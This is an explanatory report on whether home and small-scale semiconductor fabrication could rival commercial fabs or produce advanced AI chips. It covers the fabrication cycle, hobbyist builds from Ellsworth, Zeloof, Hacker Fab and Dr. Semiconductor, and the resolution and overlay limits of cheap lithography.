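# Can advanced chips be made at home? Garage fabrication, small commercial fabs and control of AI hardware

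## How is a chip made, and what would it mean to rival a commercial fab?

Semiconductor fabrication builds electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The product is the integrated circuit, or chip, a small piece of silicon (the die) that carries transistors and the metal wiring between them. A fab is a facility that makes chips. The most advanced fabs cost tens of billions of dollars, and only a handful of companies run them. Some of those companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Small-batch commercial fabs make tens to thousands of chips per order for customers, usually on processes that the leading companies moved past long ago.

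In recent years individuals and student groups have also made working transistors and simple chips in garages, sheds and ordinary rooms, using salvaged or self-built tools. Such a workshop is called a garage fab. Some people infer from these results that home fabrication could eventually rival small commercial fabs, or even supply the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). That would matter to governments, because proposals to control AI through its hardware generally assume that only a few large factories can make that hardware.

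### The fabrication cycle

A transistor on a chip is a switch. Two regions of silicon, the source and the drain, lie on either side of a narrow channel. A very thin insulating film covers the channel, and an electrode called the gate sits on top of the film. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current flow from source to drain. The current stops when the voltage is removed. Making a chip means putting these regions, films and electrodes in the right places, one patterned layer at a time.

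The cycle starts with cleaning, because a speck of dust or a trace of metal can ruin a transistor. Operators then add a film. They can grow silicon dioxide, an insulator, by heating the wafer in oxygen or steam, or they can deposit a material from a gas or in a vacuum chamber. The usual way to deposit polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals, a common gate material) uses silane, a toxic and explosive gas. In *Second IC :)*, the hobbyist Sam Zeloof describes avoiding silane by buying surplus wafers that already carried about 10 nanometres of oxide under 300 nanometres of polysilicon, so he only had to pattern them.

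Lithography patterns the wafer by drawing the circuit in a light-sensitive film called resist. An operator drips resist on the wafer and spins the wafer to spread it into an even coat. To help the resist stick to oxide, Zeloof first bakes the wafer dry and then exposes it to a vapour at about 200 °C that leaves a layer one molecule thick. Most commercial tools expose the resist by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, while maskless tools draw the pattern directly with light or an electron beam. A developer solution then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the type of resist, and leaves parts of the film below bare. An acid or a reactive gas etches those bare parts, and the operator strips off the remaining resist.

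The wafer also needs doping, which adds small amounts of elements such as phosphorus or boron to change how the silicon conducts. Commercial fabs mostly fire the atoms into the wafer with an ion implanter. Maya Posch writes in *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (2026), on the hardware site Hackaday, that an implanter is too expensive and bulky for a shed, and that the maker she describes used a spin-on glass instead. Heat drives the dopant from the glass into the silicon.

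The loop then repeats for the next layer, and each new pattern has to line up with the ones below. Alignment is easier if the polysilicon gate goes down before the doping, because the gate then shields the channel, and the source and drain form right at its edges. Engineers call this a self-aligned gate. A metal gate added afterwards has to overlap the source and drain to allow for alignment errors, and the overlap adds capacitance that slows the transistor.

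Once the transistors are in place, further passes add metal wiring. Operators test the circuits with fine probes, saw the wafer into dies, and package each working die in a housing with electrical connections. Packaging is harder for an AI accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, because it includes placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the die to feed it data quickly.

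A simple chip may need a handful of patterned layers, while an advanced one needs dozens. The extra layers make a chip harder to get right because errors compound. If each layer comes out right 99% of the time, a chip with five layers comes out right about 95% of the time, but one with fifty layers does so only about 61% of the time.

### Feature size and node names

Feature size is the width of the smallest line or gap actually made on a chip. A process node is the name of a generation of manufacturing, such as "130 nm" or "3 nm". In the early decades of the industry the name roughly matched something an engineer could measure, such as the length of the gate. For recent nodes it does not. (A nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre, and a micrometre or micron, µm, is a thousand nanometres.)

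The Nvidia H100, an AI accelerator announced in 2022, shows how loose process names have become. TechPowerUp's database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists the chip under a 5 nm process, while a TechPowerUp news item puts it on TSMC's 4 nm-class process. The process is called "4N", which according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* stands for "4nm Nvidia" and is distinct from the "N4" that TSMC offers to everyone. None of these numbers is the size of a transistor. The die has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so each takes up an average area equal to a square roughly 100 nm on a side, including its share of the wiring room and empty space.

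A comparison with the Intel 4004 also suggests that node names are not true dimensions. Intel made the 4004, its first microprocessor, in 1971 on a 10 µm process, with about 2,200 transistors on some 12 mm² of silicon. If the names were literal, going from 10 µm to 5 nm would shrink every length by a factor of 2,000 and raise density by a factor of four million. The actual gain is closer to half a million. This is still enormous, since at the 4004's density the transistors of one H100 would cover more than 400 square metres.

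Smaller transistors give more computing per area because more of them fit. Halving every length fits four times as many into the same space. Smaller transistors also give more computing per watt because they use less energy to switch. Each time a circuit charges and discharges a capacitance C at a voltage V, it uses about CV² of energy. Under the scaling rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974, halving the dimensions also halves both the capacitance and the voltage, so each switching event uses one eighth as much energy. The transistors also switch twice as fast. Four times as many transistors, switching twice as often at an eighth of the energy, therefore draw the same total power and perform eight times as many operations.

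That pattern held until the mid-2000s. After that, voltages could not fall much further without letting current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. The savings from each generation shrank but did not disappear, and a chip made on an old process still needs far more silicon and electricity to do the same work.

### The H100 as a yardstick

Here, "advanced AI chip" means a chip like the H100. NVIDIA says it has 80 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 4N process, and TechPowerUp lists its die area as 814 mm². A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty such dies. The H100's predecessor, the A100, had 54 billion transistors on a die of about the same size.

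The cloud provider Spheron lists a power draw of 700 watts for the most powerful version and a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in AI training. That speed assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the model's numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the speed is about 990 trillion operations per second, which is the fairer figure for most training.

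By late 2026 the H100 is no longer state of the art. Nvidia followed it with the H200, which pairs the same kind of die with more memory, then the Blackwell generation, which puts two large dies in one package, and then Rubin. A small fab that could match the H100 would still be several releases behind.

### Three claims about home fabrication

People who discuss garage fabs often slide between three claims that need very different evidence.

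The most modest claim is that a home workshop can produce simple working chips. Zeloof writes, about his own transistors, that it is possible to "make really good transistors with impure chemicals, no cleanroom, and homemade equipment". He adds that yield and repeatability suffer, and that he has no proper yield data yet.

A stronger claim is that a garage fab can match a small-batch commercial fab in quality, cost or turnaround on old processes. Hardly anyone claims this outright, but some groups have stated ambitions, mostly about speed. Hacker Fab, a network of student-run labs that publishes its tool designs, once listed as its first goal to make chip prototyping "as fast as 3D printing". A newer version of its documentation omits that goal but keeps the aim of a do-it-yourself version of every fabrication tool. Waterloo Hacker Fab, a Canadian student team, wants to make transistors in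 24 hours, though with a 10-micron gate, the feature size of the Intel 4004.

Companies are more ambitious. Atomic Semi is a start-up that Zeloof founded with the processor designer Jim Keller. Its job advertisement *Production Technician* describes the small, fast fab it plans as "already possible to build" with "today's technology and a few simplifications", but names no process node and does not specify the simplifications. *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company, now called Fab2, aims to turn prototypes around in hours. InchFab, another small company, has offered a set of tools for two-inch wafers for less than $1 million in total, intended for "local, economical device development and small-scale production". Both are professional ventures with paid engineers, so their success would show that a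 fab can be small, not that a hobbyist can run one at home.

The most ambitious claim is that small-scale fabrication can produce advanced AI chips. The statements that come nearest to it stop well short:

- Built In LA's *Atomic Semi*, a company profile, has the firm building its own tools and then pushing them to "more advanced geometries", without a figure.
- InchFab hoped for "eventually advanced deep sub-micron devices", a phrase that engineers normally use for features of a few hundred nanometres and below.
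- Posch sees "plenty of room to push it towards and past fabrication nodes of the 1990s". She is writing about a homemade memory array of 20 bits, and the nodes of the 1990s ran from about 800 nm down to 180 nm.
- Xebec, a user of the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, paraphrases Keller as saying in an interview that if his company could "print" chips fast enough, the method might be useful for more than prototypes.

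None of these mentions an AI accelerator. Readers extrapolate the claim about AI chips themselves, reasoning that hobbyists have reached the technology of the 1970s and their tools keep getting better, so they will eventually make AI chips too. Some enthusiasts online treat home fabrication as a future guarantee of computing freedom, and sceptics in the same discussions reply that nobody has ever made leading-edge chips on a small scale.

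The extrapolation matters most in arguments over regulation. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending controls, compares them to the rules for controlled drugs, under which factories register with the government and submit to inspection. Such a scheme works only if inspectors know where the factories are. Online objections to such rules have mostly been about whether a regulator can tell an AI chip from the graphics processor in a home computer. That objection concerns hardware people buy and doesn't support the idea that they could make it.

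### How to judge the claims

Seven measurements separate a chip that works once from a fab that can compete.

Feature size limits how many transistors fit on a die and how much energy they use. Overlay is how accurately one patterned layer lines up with the layer below. As a rough guide, the misalignment has to be less than a third of the feature size. A tool can draw a very fine line and still put it in the wrong place. Zeloof shows an example even at 10 µm, a transistor whose metal layer is misaligned enough to leave part of a contact uncovered.

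Transistor count has to be considered together with yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If transistors fail independently and a chip needs all of them, then for half of all chips to work, the failure rate can be about one in 145 for a chip with 100 transistors, but only about one in 115 billion for a chip with 80 billion. Real designs relax this requirement with spare parts, though that only helps if the process is already very close to perfect. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with some of its processing units switched off so that it can still use dies with a few defects.

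A process is repeatable if the same recipe gives transistors with the same properties on the next wafer and the next month. This matters less to a hobbyist, who can pick out the best chip, than to a customer who has designed a circuit around a certain threshold voltage (the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on) and needs every chip to have it.

Throughput, the amount of silicon a fab can process in a given time, is different from turnaround, the wait between finishing a design and holding the chip. A machine that writes patterns with an electron beam can shorten turnaround but have low throughput. It needs no mask, so it can start on a new design the same day. But as Tom's Hardware points out, one patterning step on a small chip can take it far longer than the most advanced light-based scanner needs for a whole 300 mm wafer.

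The last measurement is cost per working chip, which is the cost of materials, labour and a share of the equipment divided by the number of chips that pass their tests. If a run costs $1,000 and produces 100 dies, each working chip costs about $11 at 90% yield and $200 at 5% yield. Someone who wants a single prototype may be willing to pay the higher price, but an AI developer needs thousands of accelerators and also has to pay for the electricity to run them.

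## What have people made in garages, sheds and student labs?

The modest claim that a home workshop can produce simple working chips rests on a handful of builds. Jeri Ellsworth, an American electronics designer, had made transistors at home by 2010. Sam Zeloof made small integrated circuits in his family's garage in New Jersey from 2018. Students in the Hacker Fab network have made transistors since 2023, and in 2026 a YouTuber who goes by Dr. Semiconductor made memory cells in a garden shed. These builders have shared their methods freely but recorded much less about yield, and most of the builds have no yield figure.

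### Ellsworth's transistors

Ellsworth took two years to work out her process, according to Hackaday's *Jeri Makes Integrated Circuits* (2010). She used it to make a silicon inverter, the simplest logic gate, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Two months later she published a step-by-step video on making an NMOS transistor, the type whose channel conducts with electrons. *How to Roll Your Own NMOS Transistor* (Branwyn, 2010) lists what she used: a kiln, rust and stain remover, a liquid dopant spun onto the silicon, a wafer from eBay and some vinyl sign-making material.

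These replaced much more expensive supplies. The kiln served as a diffusion furnace, and the vinyl was presumably a stencil. The rust remover contained hydrofluoric acid, which dissolves silicon dioxide but barely etches silicon. The acid is also dangerous because it passes through skin and attacks the tissue underneath. In the comments on Hackaday's *Transistor Fabrication* (2010), a reader who said he did similar work for a living noted that a ready-made transistor costs about two cents and warned anyone copying her to be very careful with the acid.

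Ellsworth joined her transistors by hand with conductive epoxy, a glue that carries current. Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home-Made Lithographically Produced IC* treats this as the main difference between her work and Zeloof's. Lithography can print all the connections on a chip at once, but each glued connection has to be made by hand, so her method can't go much beyond a few transistors.

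### Zeloof's first chip

Zeloof credits Ellsworth as his inspiration. He writes in *IC Design Tools* that he began collecting equipment in October 2016. By February 2017 he had made a few diodes, some solar cells and a couple of transistors, according to Hackaday's *The Fab Lab Next Door* (2017). In 2018, while still in high school, he finished the Z1, an amplifier with six transistors.

Making the Z1 took 66 steps and about 12 hours per run. Zeloof started with 50 mm wafers, scored them with a laser into dies of about 16 mm², cleaned them in strong acids and grew an oxide layer on them in steam. He patterned the resist with a digital projector, shrinking the image through an old Nikon microscope with custom optics. He describes the Z1 as a four-mask design, though the masks were computer images rather than physical plates. For boron, he used a boron nitride disc or boric acid sold as roach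 and ant killer. He then coated the silicon with aluminium and etched the aluminium in hot phosphoric acid to form the gates and wiring.

He chose PMOS transistors, in which the current flows as positive charge, because they tolerate a dirty room better than NMOS transistors do. Positive ions, such as sodium from sweat, can lodge in the oxide under the gate. These ions can keep an NMOS transistor permanently on, but they only raise the voltage needed to turn on a PMOS transistor. His metal-gate transistors needed more than 10 volts. He used them to build a guitar distortion pedal and an LED blinker, which both ran on one or two nine-volt batteries.

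The gates on the Z1 were about 175 µm long, which is wider than most human hairs, though the chip also had test features as small as 2 µm. Zeloof reported a yield of up to 80% for the large features. Devices made on the same day could behave very differently. Some had "popcorn noise", sudden jumps in output that commercial manufacturers have almost eliminated by using purer materials. When he connected the chip as a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that keeps flipping between 0 and 1, it ran at about 5 kHz. He blamed the low speed mainly on poor alignment, which left too much capacitance between gate and source.

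He had no wire bonder, the machine that attaches wires to a chip, so at first he tested the chip by pressing sharp tweezers against the metal. A donor gave him a bonder that September. By July 2019 he had shortened the gate to about 4.5 µm, which he described as the state of the art in about 1975.

### The Z2 and the "1,200-transistor chip"

The Z2, from 2021, has 100 NMOS transistors with 10 µm gates made of polysilicon instead of metal. They are much better than the transistors on the Z1. They turn on at 1.1 volts, which makes them compatible with ordinary 2.5- and 3.3-volt logic. Zeloof measured more than four million times as much current through a transistor when it was on as when it was off.

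Much of the improvement came from the pre-coated wafers Zeloof bought on eBay at $45 for 25. A factory had already grown the gate oxide, the most fragile layer in the process, and sealed it under the polysilicon, so he could leave out the harshest cleaning acids. His other equipment was a hotplate, a tube furnace, the lithography set-up, a microscope and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal.

The shortcut kept him from growing the thick oxide that chipmakers normally use to insulate one part of a chip from another, because the long heating would have consumed his polysilicon. He instead used a layer of photoresist, baked hard and left permanently on the chip. He wants to change the process so that it can make CMOS, which combines NMOS and PMOS transistors. Nearly all modern logic uses CMOS because it draws very little power when idle.

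Zeloof made fifteen Z2 chips. He reported at least one that worked completely and at least two in which about 80% of the transistors worked. Hackaday gave the total as twelve, with one fully working. The most common defect was a short circuit between the source or drain and the silicon beneath it.

Press accounts made the result sound bigger than it was. *Sam Zeloof* (McLellan, 2022), a post on the blog of the chip-design software company Cadence, quotes a Wired article saying that Zeloof "produced a chip with 1,200 transistors". The 1,200 transistors were twelve separate arrays of 100 on one piece of silicon. Zeloof's own headline, which calls the Z2 a "1000+ transistor array chip", probably encouraged the mistake. He also compared the 1,200 with the 2,200 transistors in the Intel 4004, but the 4004 was a working processor, while the Z2 is a test grid that performs no computation. Each column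 of ten transistors shares a gate, and the transistors in each row are connected in series. The layout was simple enough for him to draw in Photoshop.

The yield figures give a rough idea of how far the process was from being able to make a 4004. If only one of the fifteen chips worked, and transistors failed independently, then about one transistor in 37 failed. At that rate, a chip with 2,200 transistors would effectively never work. The Z1's best yield of 80%, with six transistors per chip, implies a failure rate of about one in 27, so the second chip's transistors may not have been much more reliable, even though they performed far better. These estimates are crude because Zeloof had not finished testing, and because one bad layer can spoil many neighbouring transistors together, in which case their failures are not independent.

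Some press accounts also credit Zeloof with 300 nm features, but his own write-ups don't confirm this. He uses that figure for film thickness, both of the polysilicon on the wafers he bought and of the metal on one test chip. A film's thickness depends on how long the deposition runs, and thin films are much easier to make than narrow lines. He gives a resolution below 250 nm for his projector tool, but as the limit set by diffraction, not as the width of anything he made. He also converted an electron microscope to write patterns with its beam, but doesn't state how fine the lines were. The smallest transistor gate he reports is the 4.5 µm one from 2019.

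### Hacker Fab

In autumn 2018 Zeloof went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which had its own $100 million fabrication laboratory, according to Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018). Few students get to use such laboratories, and those who do can't rebuild the machines. Zeloof and two fellow students, Elio Bourcart and Alexander Hakim, started a student-run alternative in which the tools themselves would be part of the coursework.

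Work at Carnegie Mellon began in a basement room in January 2023. *Hacker Fab*, a webinar announcement from ECEDHA, an association of university electrical engineering departments, says the students went from an empty room to working transistors in one semester. Slides from later that year by Bourcart and Hakim, also titled *Hacker Fab*, put the cost of the 600-square-foot lab at $70,000. Waterloo's student team gives a higher figure of $100,000 over two years, which may include later spending.

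The early process made NMOS transistors with 10 µm gates in just under ten hours, of which about four were active work. Depositing the aluminium took five hours and the four patterning steps took one hour in total, so a faster lithography tool would have saved little time. On one slide, the founders warn other universities that their chips "Won't Work the First Time", because a recipe always leaves out details that nobody notices until someone else tries to follow it.

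The group's lithography tool is now its best-documented product. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that costs about $3,000 in parts and draws lines down to about 2 µm. The paper's September 2026 revision reports that the Carnegie Mellon lab uses the stepper to make NMOS transistors "reliably" with gates as short as 5 µm, and that it has helped produce hundreds of devices. The revision shows the electrical behaviour of some transistors but gives no yield. The devices are transistors and test structures, none of them a circuit comparable to the Z1 amplifier, and CMOS is still a goal.

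Gonzalez and colleagues also say that the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine, have replicated the build, which in context means the lithography tool. This is good evidence that other students can follow the instructions, but it doesn't show that either university has reproduced the transistors.

By March 2026 the network had seven established labs, according to Hacker Fab's documentation. Several of the newer ones have published ambitious targets:

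- Waterloo Hacker Fab (2024) set out to design a fab costing less than $10,000 that could make chips of 1,000 transistors at 10 µm. Four months after starting, the team had about $16,000 in funding and could draw patterns at the micron scale. The University of Waterloo still describes a reliable transistor process as the team's goal.
- Irvine Hacker Fab (2025) told prospective members that it wanted to "democratize semiconductor manufacturing". The work it offered them was on coating machines, lithography systems and control software.
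- HackerFab IITB, at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, started in August 2025 and reported a pattern with 1 µm features that December. Its roadmap still lists the furnace and the metal-deposition tool as planned. In June 2026 Backlist's *IIT Bombay undergrads are building a semiconductor fab from scratch* said that the students were reportedly approaching their first complete transistor, after ten months of work.

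The new labs seem to make fine patterns within months but take much longer to make a working transistor. That makes sense because a pattern in resist requires only a coating machine and a lithography tool, while a transistor also needs clean oxide, controlled doping, good metal contacts and several correctly aligned layers. A 1 µm pattern from Mumbai is therefore no more advanced than a 5 µm transistor from Pittsburgh.

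### Dr. Semiconductor's shed

Dr. Semiconductor, whose real name is Matthew Hartensveld, began with a cleanroom, which Zeloof had done without. In March 2026 he presented a converted garden shed with two compartments, one for changing into protective clothing and one for making chips. Hackaday's *Building a Class 100 Semiconductor Cleanroom Inside a Shed* (2026) describes smooth, epoxy-coated walls and fans that push filtered air into the room, so that air leaks outwards and keeps dust out. The filters clean the air hundreds of times an hour, according to PC Gamer's *How to make your very own semiconductor-class cleanroom in a wooden shed*.

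TechSpot reports that Hartensveld measured about 40 particles per cubic foot with a borrowed particle counter, and fewer than 100 near the edges of the room. That meets the Class 100 cleanroom limit of 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot. A Hackaday reader who had worked in such rooms suspected that the reading was a best case, taken when nobody had disturbed the air for a while. The shed also holds a plasma etcher, a vacuum furnace, a fume hood, a 3D-printed coating machine, a metal-deposition system and a lithography machine based on a microscope. Hartensveld says the lithography machine can draw features below 1 µm, but the memory he made with his equipment doesn't prove that.

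The memory followed in April 2026. It was a five-by-four array of cells that could store 20 bits, and he called it the first RAM made at home. Each cell was a simple form of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, in which a capacitor stores a bit as electric charge and a transistor controls access to it. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* reports that he grew an oxide layer about 330 nm thick and measured a capacitance of 12 picofarads per cell. Like Zeloof's 300 nm, the 330 nm is a thickness, not a feature size.

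The cells could store a bit and have it read back, but they leaked charge. They needed refreshing after about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 64 milliseconds for commercial DRAM, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*. The gap in quality is larger than the difference in refresh times, because a modern commercial cell has roughly a thousandth of the capacitance. The homemade cell therefore starts with far more charge and still loses it sooner. Hartensveld tested the cells one at a time with fine probes, and the coverage doesn't report how many of the twenty worked. He plans to build a much larger array that he can connect to a computer.

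Tom's Hardware's *Mad scientist makes LEDs in his backyard* describes how he made blue light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in August 2026. He started with a sapphire wafer that already carried gallium nitride, the material that produces the light. Factories etch gallium nitride with chlorine gas, which was too hazardous for him, so he cut the pattern with a laser from eBay set up in his bathroom. He then pressed on indium as a contact, connected a nine-volt battery and got blue light. An LED is much simpler than a memory array, and the difficult crystal growth had happened before he received the wafer.

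### What the builders bought

All of these builders started with wafers made by others. A separate industry grows large, nearly perfect silicon crystals and slices them into polished discs. Zeloof also bought the gate oxide and polysilicon for the Z2, and Hartensveld bought his gallium nitride.

The cheap lithography tools depend on bought parts too. The Hacker Fab stepper is built around a projector kit from Texas Instruments, which contains a chip covered in tiny movable mirrors. That chip comes from an industrial fab and is far more complex than the homemade chips the stepper helps make. Gonzalez and colleagues say the kit is often out of stock and suggest another projector that requires changes to the optics.

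Second-hand equipment accounts for some of the low prices. Zeloof paid $1,000 for a broken electron microscope that had originally cost $250,000, according to McLellan, and repaired it himself. Hacker Fab pays closer to full price for several of its tools. Its documentation lists $17,400 for a plasma etcher, $15,800 for a chip-probing station and $11,400 for vacuum pumps and a gauge. Together these cost almost fifteen times as much as the stepper. Waterloo's target of a complete fab for less than $10,000 would require cheap replacements for nearly all of these tools.

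Photoresist was the one major chemical Zeloof found hard to get. It can cost $8,000 a gallon, and he writes that suppliers won't ship even samples to a home address. He spent about two weeks trying to make his own from a 1950s Kodak recipe. He got it to form patterns, but he describes the project as incomplete. Most hobbyists would still need a contact in a university or a company to get photoresist.

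### Progress since 2018

Zeloof once drew a half-joking graph in which his chips improved faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His chips went from six transistors in 2018 to 100 in 2021, doubling roughly every nine or ten months. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and the growth has not continued. None of the later builds described here has put more than 100 working transistors on a chip. The shortest gate is still Zeloof's 4.5 µm from 2019, and Hacker Fab's best figure seven years later is 5 µm.

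The stall doesn't prove that hobbyists have hit a physical limit. Zeloof left the garage to found a company, and student labs put much of their effort into teaching and into tools that others can copy. The listed cost of Hacker Fab's stepper fell from $6,000 in 2023 to about $3,000, and the network now includes student labs in the United States, Canada and India. The main change since 2021, though, is that more people can attempt a simple transistor, not that they can make more complex chips.

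| Build | Year | Result | Gate length | Yield | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsworth | 2010 | Single transistors and a hand-wired inverter | No figure | No figure | Hackaday, Branwyn |
| Zeloof's Z1 | 2018 | Amplifier with 6 transistors | 175 µm; about 4.5 µm in 2019 | Up to 80% | Zeloof |
| Zeloof's Z2 | 2021 | Test array of 100 transistors | 10 µm | At least 1 of 15 chips fully working | Zeloof |
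| Hacker Fab, Carnegie Mellon | 2023 onwards | Hundreds of devices, including NMOS transistors | 10 µm in 2023; later 5 µm | No figure | Bourcart and Hakim, Gonzalez and colleagues |
| Dr. Semiconductor's memory | 2026 | Array of 20 DRAM cells | No figure | No figure | SlashGear, Tom's Hardware |
| Dr. Semiconductor's LEDs | 2026 | Blue LEDs on bought gallium nitride | Not applicable | No figure | Tom's Hardware |

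## How fine a pattern can cheap lithography draw, and how fast?

The shortest transistor gate in any of the garage builds is about 4.5 µm long. The finest lines on an advanced chip are more than a hundred times narrower, and how far a garage fab could close that gap depends first on its lithography. A cheap tool that draws with light soon reaches the limit that lens physics sets on line width. An electron beam can draw much finer lines, but it draws one spot at a time and can take days to cover an area that a commercial scanner exposes in under a second.

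### The resolution formula

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so no lens can focus it to a perfect point. Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a lithography tool can print with a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather and focus, and it can't exceed 1 in air. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the illumination angle and the mask design. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit for k₁.

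Strictly speaking, the formula limits how closely a tool can pack features. An operator can make a single line narrower than CD by overexposing the resist on either side of it. But in a dense row, one exposure can't make both the lines and the gaps narrower than CD, and the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on how tightly those rows are packed.

The $3,000 Hacker Fab stepper uses 410 nm light and a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.25. Gonzalez and colleagues use a factor of 0.61, which comes from the more cautious requirement that two neighbouring spots of light still look separate. This gives a theoretical resolution of 0.61 × 410 / 0.25, or about 1,000 nm (1 µm). In practice the stepper has achieved 2 µm, about twice the theoretical figure.

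The stepper's wavelength is not the main obstacle to finer patterns. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the company's first machines used 436 nm light and printed 1 µm features. Later machines used 365 nm light, not much shorter than the stepper's, and eventually printed 220 nm features. Most of that gain must have come from better lenses and processes.

A hobbyist could try something similar by replacing the stepper's 10× microscope lens with a 100× lens, which might have a numerical aperture of 0.9. With the same factor of 0.61, the formula gives about 280 nm, close to the diffraction limit Zeloof quotes for his projector tool. But each exposure would cover only a hundredth of the area. Depth of focus, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the numerical aperture, would also fall from about 6.6 µm to 0.5 µm, and a coat of resist is often thicker than that.

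Commercial scanners draw finer patterns by improving every term in the formula. The best machines using 193 nm laser light project it through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, and that the optics are more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh more than a tonne. The formula gives a limit of 36 nm for these machines, and ASML reports 38 nm.

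EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their numerical aperture is lower, at 0.33, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and SK hynix assemble industry-first 'commercial' High-NA EUV system* gives their resolution as 13 nm, and that of the newest version, with an aperture of 0.55, as 8 nm.

| Tool | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Limit if k₁ = 0.25 | Reported resolution | k₁ this implies |
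|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker Fab stepper | 410 nm | 0.25 | 410 nm | 2,000 nm | 1.22 |
| Immersion scanner | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV scanner | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV scanner | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The stepper therefore has some room to improve even with its present lens and lamp. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest water immersion and optical proximity correction, which distorts the pattern in advance so that it prints correctly. Even with a perfect process, this lens would be limited to 410 nm, more than ten times coarser than an immersion scanner's limit.

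### Repeated patterning and overlay

The 38 nm limit applies to a single exposure. Chipmakers get below it by splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones. They print every second line, etch those lines into a film underneath, coat the wafer with fresh resist and print the missing lines in the gaps. The finished lines sit twice as close together as the lines from either exposure.

One immersion exposure can print a pattern that repeats every 76 nm or so at best, with 38 nm lines and 38 nm gaps. Semiconductor Digest describes a wiring layer that repeats every 48 nm, made with three rounds of exposure and etching. Chipmakers can also double the number of lines from a single exposure by coating the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removing the line, which leaves two narrow walls. They still need further exposures to cut the walls into useful shapes.

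All of this depends on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up one pattern with another. If the scanner prints a whole row of lines at once, a small placement error shifts them all together, and the gaps between them stay equal. If it prints every other line first and the rest in a second pass, any error in placing the second set changes the gaps. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide. If the second set lands 5 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 15 nm and 25 nm. If it lands 20 nm too far, the lines touch and the circuit has a short.

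In *Scope and Limit of Lithography to the End of Moore's Law*, a talk from TSMC, Lin (2012) put the necessary overlay at 9.6 nm for 45 nm lines and 2.4 nm for 11 nm lines. Both are about a fifth of the line width, stricter than the usual rule of thumb of a third. Commercial machines have met these requirements. ASML's best immersion scanner had an overlay of 4.6 nm in 2007, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). Raaijmakers (2021) reports 1 nm for a later model, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm for its successor.

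Repeated patterning is expensive, because each round adds processing steps and chances for defects. Chinese chipmakers have to rely on it because export controls keep them from buying EUV machines. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that most of their leading-edge production is still at around the 7 nm level and that the extra steps are straining their finances. EUV doesn't entirely remove the need for repeated patterning. Fred Chen wrote on SemiWiki in 2025 that the lines expected at the "2nm" node are finer than a current EUV machine can print in one exposure.

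A garage fab could in principle use the same technique, which needs no special optics. But the Hacker Fab stepper aligns layers only to within about 5 µm, so it cannot reliably place a second set of 2 µm lines in 2 µm gaps. Its lines are about fifty times coarser than an immersion scanner's, and its alignment is more than five thousand times worse.

### The $3,000 stepper, part by part

The stepper projects an image from a computer through a microscope lens, which shrinks it onto the resist. The idea is about twenty years old. Naiser, Mai and colleagues (2006), in *A versatile maskless microscope projection photolithography system*, used a similar arrangement of projector chip and microscope to make DNA test chips. Gonzalez and colleagues also cite a more recent laboratory tool that reached 2 µm for about $3,000. They mainly add free documentation and software that automates much of the work.

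The projector chip replaces a mask. Its mirrors form an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The builders swap the projector's blue LED for a 410 nm one that suits the resist. The lens shrinks the image to 1.04 by 0.58 mm, so each pixel is about 0.54 µm wide on the chip being made. One exposure takes eight seconds.

After each exposure, a stage driven by three small motors moves the chip to the next position. In theory, the motors can move it in steps of 79 nm. In tests, the stage resolved moves of 1 µm, and repeats of the same move agreed to within a few hundred nanometres. But moves of 50 µm and longer missed the requested distance by roughly 2% to 9%, so a 250 µm move could be off by 5 to 22 µm. These errors are repeatable, so software could in principle correct them, but the team has not yet tested this.

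A camera images the chip through the same lens, at 0.62 µm per pixel. The operator positions the chip under red light, which doesn't expose the resist, and may then have to refocus because red and near-ultraviolet light focus at different heights.

The alignment software searches the camera image for markers left by the first exposure. The team tried two simpler methods before settling on a trained object-detection model. In their evaluation, the model found about 85% of the markers, and about 8% of its detections were wrong. Later layers are harder to align because the chip has to leave the machine for etching and other steps. When it returns, the software scans the surface, stitches the images together and calculates how far to shift and rotate the next pattern. Automatic alignment of later layers is unfinished for patterns that span several exposures.

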